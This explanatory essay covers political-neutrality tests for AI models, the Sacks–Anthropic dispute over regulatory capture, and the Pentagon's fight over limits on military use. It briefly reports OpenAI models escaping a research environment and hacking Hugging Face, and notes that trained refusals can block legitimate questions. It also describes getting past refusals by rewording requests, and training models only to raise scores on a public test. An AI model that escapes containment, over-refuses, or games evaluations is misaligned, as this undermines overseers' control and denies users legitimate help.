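Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers, according to Stanford GSB. The respondents compared models head to head without knowing which model had written which answer. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 such evaluations.

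On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats and Republicans agreed that almost every model favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. When the researchers added a short instruction to be neutral, respondents, especially Republicans, saw less slant.

This method doesn't depend on a developer's idea of fairness or on another model's judgment. But it measures perceived slant, and a reader may call a true answer biased when it helps the other party. Many Democrats agreed that the answers leaned their way, and they had no obvious partisan reason to say so, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out for every question. The ratings also cover only American opinion and models from early 2025 or before, so an agency buying a newer model would have to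 collect new ratings.

### Tests for a government's official narratives

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested Chinese models more narrowly, for repetition of the Chinese Communist Party's (CCP's) official claims. Its testers ask a model politically sensitive questions and check the answers against a list of CCP talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of those talking points that the model's answers match.

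DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The rates were still fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that on one dataset DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights on its own machines, so the slant probably came from the models themselves rather than a filter on DeepSeek's website.

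The language of the question can matter more than the choice of model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched about 26% of talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had since expanded its list of questions. CEPA describes an audit in which DeepSeek answered questions on the Ukraine war largely accurately in English and Ukrainian, but endorsed Kremlin talking points in several of its Russian answers, which an English-only test would have missed.

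The result also depends on who writes the list of claims. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports that five Chinese models failed to give accurate information in 60% of responses to prompts about false pro-Beijing claims. This is far above CAISI's rates, partly because NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, built its prompts around the false claims. One example is the claim that Taiwan is part of China. Sovereignty over Taiwan is disputed, so this claim is harder to mark as simply false than an invented event.

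Questions about China may not be enough to detect slant either. In *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment by the European think tank CEIAS, some Chinese models responded to questions about human rights in other countries by reciting China's official positions. But a model's origin is an unreliable guide to its slant. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that responded that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it that responded that the evidence showed they existed. A buyer would have to test the specific model it intends to use. CAISI has stopped publishing narrative scores, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026).

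### Why the methods rank the same models differently

The three developers below do well or badly depending on the test.

| Developer | Even-handedness on paired prompts (Anthropic) | Slant that Americans perceived (Polarization Research Lab) | Swiss referenda (Barmettler) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Least | Refused 98% of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | In between | Voted no on 45 of 48 (Grok 4.20) |
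| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | Most | Voted with the majority on 47 of 48 (GPT-5.4) |

The results disagree partly because the tests used different model versions under different conditions, and partly because the methods measure different things. A model could take left-wing positions on a questionnaire and still write equally good essays for both parties in response to paired prompts, and both results would be accurate. Readers might also rate its answers as left-leaning because of its vocabulary or the order of its arguments. None of these methods would show whether the model repeats the Chinese government's claims about Taiwan.

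Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can also appreciably change the scores. It ran Claude with the system prompt from its own app, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Gemini still came first, but this difference in set-up may have widened Claude's lead over GPT-5.

### Developers that grade their own models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded Anthropic's test and was also one of the models tested. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade a test that covered only OpenAI's models, including GPT-5 thinking. A model may favour answers that resemble its own. OpenAI's 30% improvement is especially vulnerable to this problem because a GPT-5 model rated the GPT-5 models as less biased than the older ones.

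Anthropic's results contain some evidence that Claude did not simply favour Claude models when grading. It rated two competitors above both Claude models. GPT-5, given the same instructions, agreed with Claude's verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test with another grader.

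But two graders can agree and both be wrong if they make the same mistakes. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models classify news articles by political leaning. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. They correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. If models make the same mistakes when grading chatbot answers, adding a second grader from another company won't necessarily correct them.

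Even with a neutral grader, the developer would still decide what counts as fair. Anthropic trains Claude towards traits such as discussing political topics objectively and avoiding strong partisan stances, then tests for similar qualities. OpenAI likewise based its grading instructions on its own published rules for model behaviour. Each test helps check whether the company has met its own goal, but a customer with a different idea of fairness may reasonably not care about the result.

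*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new prompt pairs from the categories in Anthropic's published test and used them in training to try to make a small Llama model more even-handed. This is legitimate research, but a vendor could do the same merely to raise its model's score on the test.

### Whether neutrality can only be approximated

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be fully neutral, so no test could certify one as such. According to the paper, moderate views are also political positions, so there is no neutral point between left and right, and saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or be certain of a developer's intentions. Training data and human raters add further biases. Because models answer partly at random, even one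 that is neutral on average will sometimes give a slanted answer.

The argument is stronger against neutrality as a midpoint than against neutrality as equal treatment, which is closer to what paired prompts test. A model can write equally good speeches for a socialist and a libertarian without finding a point halfway between them. The claim about silence shows that equal treatment can have unequal effects, but we don't usually call a referee biased because the stronger team wins. A developer's intentions are hard to know, but that doesn't show that they cannot be neutral.

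Equal treatment still requires a political judgment about which views are the two sides of an issue and which are too fringe to deserve equal treatment. Fisher and colleagues discuss "reasonable pluralism", in which a model presents all reasonable viewpoints, and concede that what counts as reasonable is contentious. So it seems that a model can be neutral relative to a chosen set of comparisons, but that the choice of set won't be neutral.

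Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it. They compare these on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Refusal is safe, clear and fair but not useful. Giving everyone the same answer fails only on user control, because it doesn't adapt to what each person wants.

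In obvious cases, people can agree on which of two models is closer to neutral without agreeing on what full neutrality is. For example, a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other is less neutral than one that writes three careful paragraphs for both. Close cases are harder to rank without an agreed ideal, because the order may depend on how much weight the tester gives to tone, length or counterarguments. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score from its grader.

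### Whether a test could decide a purchasing dispute

Current tests could probably identify an extreme case of political slant. If a model wrote campaign speeches for one party but refused a fifth of the matching requests for the other, most graders would notice the difference when comparing its responses to paired prompts.

These tests could not settle a close comparison between models. In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored three points apart. Chance in the selection of prompts would move a score of 95% by only about one point either way, if each of the 1,350 pairs is an independent pass or fail. The choice of grader is a bigger problem, since Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of the pairs that both graded. Anthropic itself treats the top four models as similarly even-handed and says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

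These methods also don't measure intent, so a vendor could accept a bad score and still deny that it had broken the order's ban on intentional slant. The Energy Department's clause is easier to test because it also covers unintended slant, but a list of prompt pairs can include only some of the viewpoints the clause protects.

Without an agreed test, an agency and a vendor could each cite one that supports its case. They could avoid much of this disagreement by writing a test into the contract. They would need to agree on the prompt pairs, model version, system prompt, graders and pass mark, and to score refusals separately. People from both political parties could check a sample of the grades. A failed test would then be a breach of the contract, even if the agency and vendor still disagreed about what neutrality means.

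## Regulation and the charge of regulatory capture

The neutrality rules cover only what the government buys, but the administration and Anthropic have also fought over what laws should apply to every large developer. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", accused the company of regulatory capture.

### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when a firm shapes regulation to its own advantage. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries usually acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit from it. For example, an established company might support a licence fee that it can afford and a newcomer can't. The term also covers cases where officials gradually come to serve the industry they oversee, perhaps because they hope to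 work in it later.

Almost every large company lobbies to influence the rules. Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, in which the rules serve the company at the public's expense, but even heavy lobbying may not.

A company can also sincerely support a rule that helps it. The economist Bruce Yandle described this mixture of motives in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers liked the bans because they closed the legal competition for a day. A single company can have both kinds of motive, so evidence that Anthropic would profit from a law doesn't show that its safety concerns are fake. Nor would its sincerity show that the law is good.

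### The charge and Anthropic's reply

The public dispute began with an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who heads its policy work. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Sacks replied on X the next day, 14 October 2025, that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

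Sacks had made a similar complaint on his podcast that May. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him, quotes him as calling loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about". He thought Anthropic hyped them far beyond the evidence and had an agenda in doing so.

By August 2026 Sacks had left the czar's post and was attacking a proposal for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. He attributed the idea to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sacks said the body would really be a government agency that tests and approves models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted it would become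 "pure regulatory capture".

Clark called the original attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed the ten-year moratorium on state laws because the moratorium offered no federal alternative.

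Since Congress was moving too slowly, Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Amodei said the bill exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

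### The capture argument

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, summarises Sacks's view as a claim that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow. The argument has three premises:

1. Anthropic exaggerates the risks of AI.
2. The rules it supports burden its rivals more than they burden Anthropic.
3. Anthropic gains from this, and the gain explains its support.

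Strict rules could be justified even if Anthropic profits from them, provided the risks are as serious as the company claims. Rules that burden everyone equally give Anthropic no advantage over its rivals.

### Whether Anthropic exaggerates the risks

Sacks accepts that the risks are legitimate, so the disagreement is about how likely and how close they are. That is hard to settle, because the absence of a disaster so far doesn't refute a warning about a 10% chance of one.

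Some of the evidence since October 2025 favours Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later paused parts of its training for two weeks. The incident supports the warning that developers can lose control of their systems, but it provides little evidence about biological weapons or unemployment, which Sacks also accused Anthropic of sensationalising.

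Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, objects that the companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from talking about existential risk. Worried employees often resign so they can speak. Mowshowitz argues that companies using fear as marketing would not silence the people best placed to spread it. This is some evidence against the charge, but I doubt it would persuade Sacks, since a company preparing to sell shares has ordinary reasons to control what employees say while its chief executive delivers the warnings himself.

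Anthropic's competitors have also given warnings. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development in September 2026, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Sacks could answer that these men run frontier companies too and would benefit from rules that keep newcomers out. But he had accused one company of using regulation against its rivals, not the leading developers of acting together against everyone else.

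### Whether the rules burden rivals more

The main state and federal proposals limit their heaviest duties to large companies or expensive models.

Anthropic gave qualified support to California's SB 1047 in 2024, after legislators made changes it had asked for. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic then became the only major AI company to openly back SB 53, The Decoder reports, and Newsom signed that bill in 2025.

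Utah's HB 286 and the federal FRONTIER Act use similar limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) and Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

| Bill | Main threshold | Outcome by late November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Models that cost over $100 million to develop, or that need a set amount of computation | Vetoed | Campus Technology |
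| California SB 53 (2025) | Heaviest duties from $500 million in annual revenue | In force | Amodei |
| Utah HB 286 (2026) | Training above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties from $500 million in revenue | Died in the state Senate | Broadband Breakfast |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Training above 10^26 operations; duties vary with the developer's size | Under revision in the House | Ripon Advance |

Amodei's description of SB 53 slightly overstates the exemption for smaller developers. Every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a full safety framework. Still, very few startups can afford to train a model with that much computation, and the law doesn't cover a startup that builds an app on another company's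 model.

Thresholds that exempt smaller companies don't entirely stop regulation from favoring the largest ones. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year (an invented figure). A company that has just reached $500 million in revenue would pay 2% of it. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would pay about 0.015%. Relative to revenue, the burden would be heaviest for a company that has just outgrown the exemption, which may be the most likely new competitor.

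Kahn accepts that large firms find compliance easier, but he doubts that this matters much. He points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is imperfect because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. But this difference also helps Amodei's case, because the cost of publishing a safety plan will rarely keep out a newcomer that already needs an enormous amount of money for chips.

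SB 53 gives Anthropic no exemption that OpenAI, Google or Meta lacks. The law required little new work from Anthropic because it had published a safety framework in 2023, but the other three companies had also published frameworks by early 2025.

The premise is stronger for an agency that must approve models before release. A disclosure law mostly takes up staff time, but a queue for testing could delay a product by months, which would probably hurt a small developer with one model more than a company with many. Sacks also worries about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall such a model once people have copied it, so an approving agency might treat it more strictly. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. Whether such rules would protect smaller companies depends on the restrictions,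 which he did not specify.

### What Anthropic gains and loses

Anthropic has taken some positions that cost it business. In October 2025 Amodei wrote that the company was the only frontier developer to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control, and that this had cost it significant short-term revenue, though he gave no figure. Its refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms, which later sections cover, was also costly. Amodei also wants the United States to keep advanced chips out of Chinese data centres, but that policy costs Anthropic little and would hold back its Chinese competitors.

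Anthropic's reputation in Washington has also suffered. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. A company trying to win favours from its regulator would presumably have avoided a public fight with the administration. But Anthropic could be betting on a later administration, or on business customers who want a cautious supplier.

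Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $7 billion in October 2025 to $65 billion the following August, so the company could clearly bear the costs of its positions. This growth isn't evidence of regulatory capture, though, because it came partly from demand for coding tools.

Companies can also gain from weaker rules. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, as Lau and colleagues report. If capture means shaping rules to a firm's advantage, loosening a rule can qualify just as creating one can. Venture capitalists such as Sacks may also profit from light regulation. Financial interests are a reason to check the arguments on both sides.

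### Lobbying and political spending

Anthropic has expanded its lobbying and hired firms with ties to each party, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). In February 2026 the company appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, reports that Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Representative Jay Obernolte's campaign and second for Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after the Hugging Face attack. Federal law bars companies from giving money directly to candidates, so rankings like these reflect donations from employees and from committees that employees fund. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would have overridden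 some state laws, which fits Anthropic's stated preference for a federal standard.

Larger sums go through outside groups. The Stanford Review identifies Anthropic as the main funder of Public First, a nonprofit that finances Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's campaigning arm in February 2026. Leading the Future, a political committee on the other side, opposes strict state AI laws. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, and its first backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These early figures don't show what each side eventually spent, but they make it hard to portray Anthropic as the only company trying to buy influence.

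Trade groups lobby as well. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI.

### Federal action against state AI laws

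State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, by CCIA's count. Trump responded that December with Executive Order 14365, which opposed state AI laws but made an exception for child protection. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised headlines that wrongly claimed he had blocked state laws.

The administration could still put pressure on state legislators. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and let whistleblowers sue. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is a Republican, and a House committee passed it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia defeated a sitting senator in the June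 primary with 69.5% of the vote.

The HB 286 episode weakens the claim that the administration is mainly protecting startups. The bill's heaviest duties applied only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and the White House did not ask for a higher threshold.

The administration also objects that regulation would help China, which Sacks says will not adopt the same constraints. Kahn replies that China's rules on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. These rules show that China regulates AI, but labelling rules are much less likely to slow development than a requirement to get each model approved.

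Congress considered several ways to limit state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported in June on a bipartisan House draft with a three-year freeze on those laws. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft. The narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

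Trump, meanwhile, rejected the case for regulation. On 14 September he told Huang that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Axios reported that he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he chose self-policing through the voluntary White House accord.

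On the day of the accord, the president also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order places no duties on private parties. The order requires the president's science adviser to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could change which products existing AI laws cover.

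Trump held to this position after the November elections. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the technology needed watching but that the United States opposed any form of strict regulation, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*.

On the same day, Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, released an outline of a very different version that would set a federal minimum and leave stricter state laws in place. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

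Other Democrats are preparing bills on independent safety assessments and on companies' liability for harm, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. Trump could veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if everyone voted. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has members from both parties, but it is far from certain that that many Republicans would vote against the president.

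### How the developers' positions moved

OpenAI has moved furthest toward supporting regulation. According to The Decoder, it tried to pressure supporters of SB 53 with legal threats in 2025. On 9 September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). This makes it harder to argue that only Anthropic wants regulation or could comply with it.

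But a call for national rules can be a call for more regulation or for less, since a federal law might create duties where none exist or replace strict state laws with milder ones. Much depends on whether states may still set stricter rules, as the difference between Trahan's two versions shows.

Musk joined the calls for a slowdown in September, after his company xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI law. The two actions are consistent if he objects to that law in particular or to state regulation in general.

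Meta's Mark Zuckerberg dissented, implying on 15 September that the industry did not need a collective slowdown and citing Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). By this reasoning, each company can decide for itself when to wait. Supporters of binding rules doubt this will work, because a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

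### Effective altruism and who speaks for safety

In autumn 2026 the administration extended its attack on Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill helped start it in 2009 with a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Some of its followers came to see advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity, and many took jobs in AI safety.

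Sacks described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025. Roytburg (2025) reports that he blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by effective altruist billionaires. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

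A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House that month. Curi and Caputo report that the memo named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network and accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to their interest in animal welfare.

One argument about regulation is that effective altruists, a small group with unusual values, fund much of the AI safety field, so politicians mistake their opinions for independent expertise. Parts of this are true. Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to effective altruism, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

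The claim of coordination is weaker. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. The Stanford Review linked the two nonprofits that supported the letter to the movement through shared funders, past jobs, political donations and, in one case, an account on the movement's online forum. Such ties are common in any field with few donors, and they show neither that anyone directed the signatories nor whether the warnings are correct.

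This charge is also hard to reconcile with the charge of capture. If Amodei is an ideologue who believes that AI may destroy humanity, he is not inventing the danger to sell more of Anthropic's products. One company could have both motives, as in Yandle's account, but critics would then need separate evidence for each.

Nolan and Forlini interpret the campaign as an attempt to discredit concern about AI before it turns into legislation. It did not obviously work, since 63% of Americans in a later poll they cite said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The movement's critics outside the administration include a Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company and told Axios that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

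Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from the effective altruist label. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with it, and her brother says he is not a member of the movement. The movement's organisations responded mostly by trying to explain themselves better. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said its ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", according to the Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Others at the movement's New York conference in October denied that it was a single bloc and pointed out that it has no leader. Some members wanted a stronger response. *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a post on the movement's forum, called the campaign against it worse than any earlier crisis and complained that everyone was carrying on as usual.

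## "All lawful uses" and limits on military use

Anthropic's most damaging dispute with the administration began as a contract negotiation. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions. A developer can limit a customer's use of a model in at least five ways, though both sides talked about "safeguards" or "constraints" as if these were a single thing.

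### Five kinds of limit

Suppose a military analyst asks a model to work out, from phone-location records, who attended a protest in Ohio.

The developer's usage policy, its own rules for customers, might forbid the request. The developer can rewrite this policy at any time. OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. A usage policy binds the Pentagon only if the contract incorporates it.

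Neither side can change a contract term alone. If the Pentagon has promised not to track protesters, the analyst's request is a breach, and the developer can end the contract or sue. The developer would first have to find out about the request, which is difficult on a classified network.

Technical safeguards don't depend on anyone keeping a promise. One is a classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and can block them. Another is running the model only in a data centre, so that it cannot steer a drone that has lost its connection. But a classifier can assess only the text it receives. If an analyst asks which devices were in a certain area between noon and four, the request may not show that their owners were protesters.

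A developer can also train the model to refuse. This training stays with the model wherever it runs, including on machines the developer can't access. It is less exact than a contract, because training produces tendencies rather than firm rules. The analyst might get an answer by rewording the request, and the model might refuse a colleague's legitimate question about crowd safety.

Finally, the supplier may be able to change the model or cut off access. That would stop the analyst and every other user of the same service, whatever they were doing. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers has much more power to do this than one that has handed over a copy.

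Anthropic sought contract terms limiting military use. The Pentagon objected to usage policies and wanted a term permitting any lawful use. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording and relied more on technical safeguards. The Pentagon's worry that Anthropic might alter or withdraw Claude during an operation is part of the litigation over the supply chain designation, which the next section covers.

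### From the July 2025 contract to the break

Anthropic and three other American companies each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks, and the Pentagon used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

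Hegseth set out a new policy on 9 January 2026 in a memo to senior officials, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). Most of the memo is about speed. He wanted the Pentagon to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the match between what a model does and what people want it to do.)

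In the memo, Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, a rule about training that resembles the neutrality standard for civilian agencies. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

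Hegseth did not define "ideological tuning" or say who decides whether a use is lawful. Read literally, the paragraph doesn't forbid technical safeguards, and it forbids trained refusals only if they are ideological. Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" the strategy would remove. The blockers Hegseth himself listed were more bureaucratic, such as slow contracting, testing and certification, but he also told officials to align all existing AI guidance with the memo.

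Anthropic replied publicly on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he refused to allow two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

His objection to autonomous weapons, which he defined as weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement, was mostly practical. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

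Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, even where it is legal because the law has not caught up with what AI can do.

According to Amodei, Anthropic's contracts had never included either use. If so, the Pentagon was asking to widen an existing agreement rather than objecting to a new restriction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the same account in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, adding that Anthropic was willing to either continue under the old contract or end it. He calls "all lawful use" highly unusual language. It may be unusual only because few suppliers try to restrict lawful uses.

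By then the Pentagon had issued an ultimatum, which Grantham-Philips explained in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. The 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

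Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other treats it as essential. They are in tension, but an official could hold both views, because a military that depends on a product has more reason to worry if the supplier can restrict it. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon would want to force a supplier it considered untrustworthy to keep supplying it.

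On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says a letter confirming it arrived on 4 March. The Pentagon took months to stop using Claude. In October a spokesperson said it had done so, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Anthropic kept the rest of the government as a customer. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes a 27 October agreement with GSA that gives federal, state and local agencies 40% off Claude.

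### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and published the main clauses a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company said it had three red lines: its technology must not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Although the first two are essentially Anthropic's exceptions, Anthropic was unable to sign an agreement.

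Part of the answer is that OpenAI's contract ties its red lines to what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes". The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". For intelligence work, the original clauses ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and directives. Anthropic wanted exceptions that would apply even to uses the law allowed.

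OpenAI's other protections are technical. The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. OpenAI controls and can update its "safety stack", the classifiers and other software around the model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government's staff. OpenAI argued that these measures made its red lines easier to enforce than Anthropic's, because other developers had weakened their technical guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Outsiders can't check this comparison without the text of Anthropic's contract.

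The critics quoted most often in the following days were not reassured. The Decoder wrote that "all lawful use" leaves plenty of room for interpretation. It also reported that users moved to Claude, which overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

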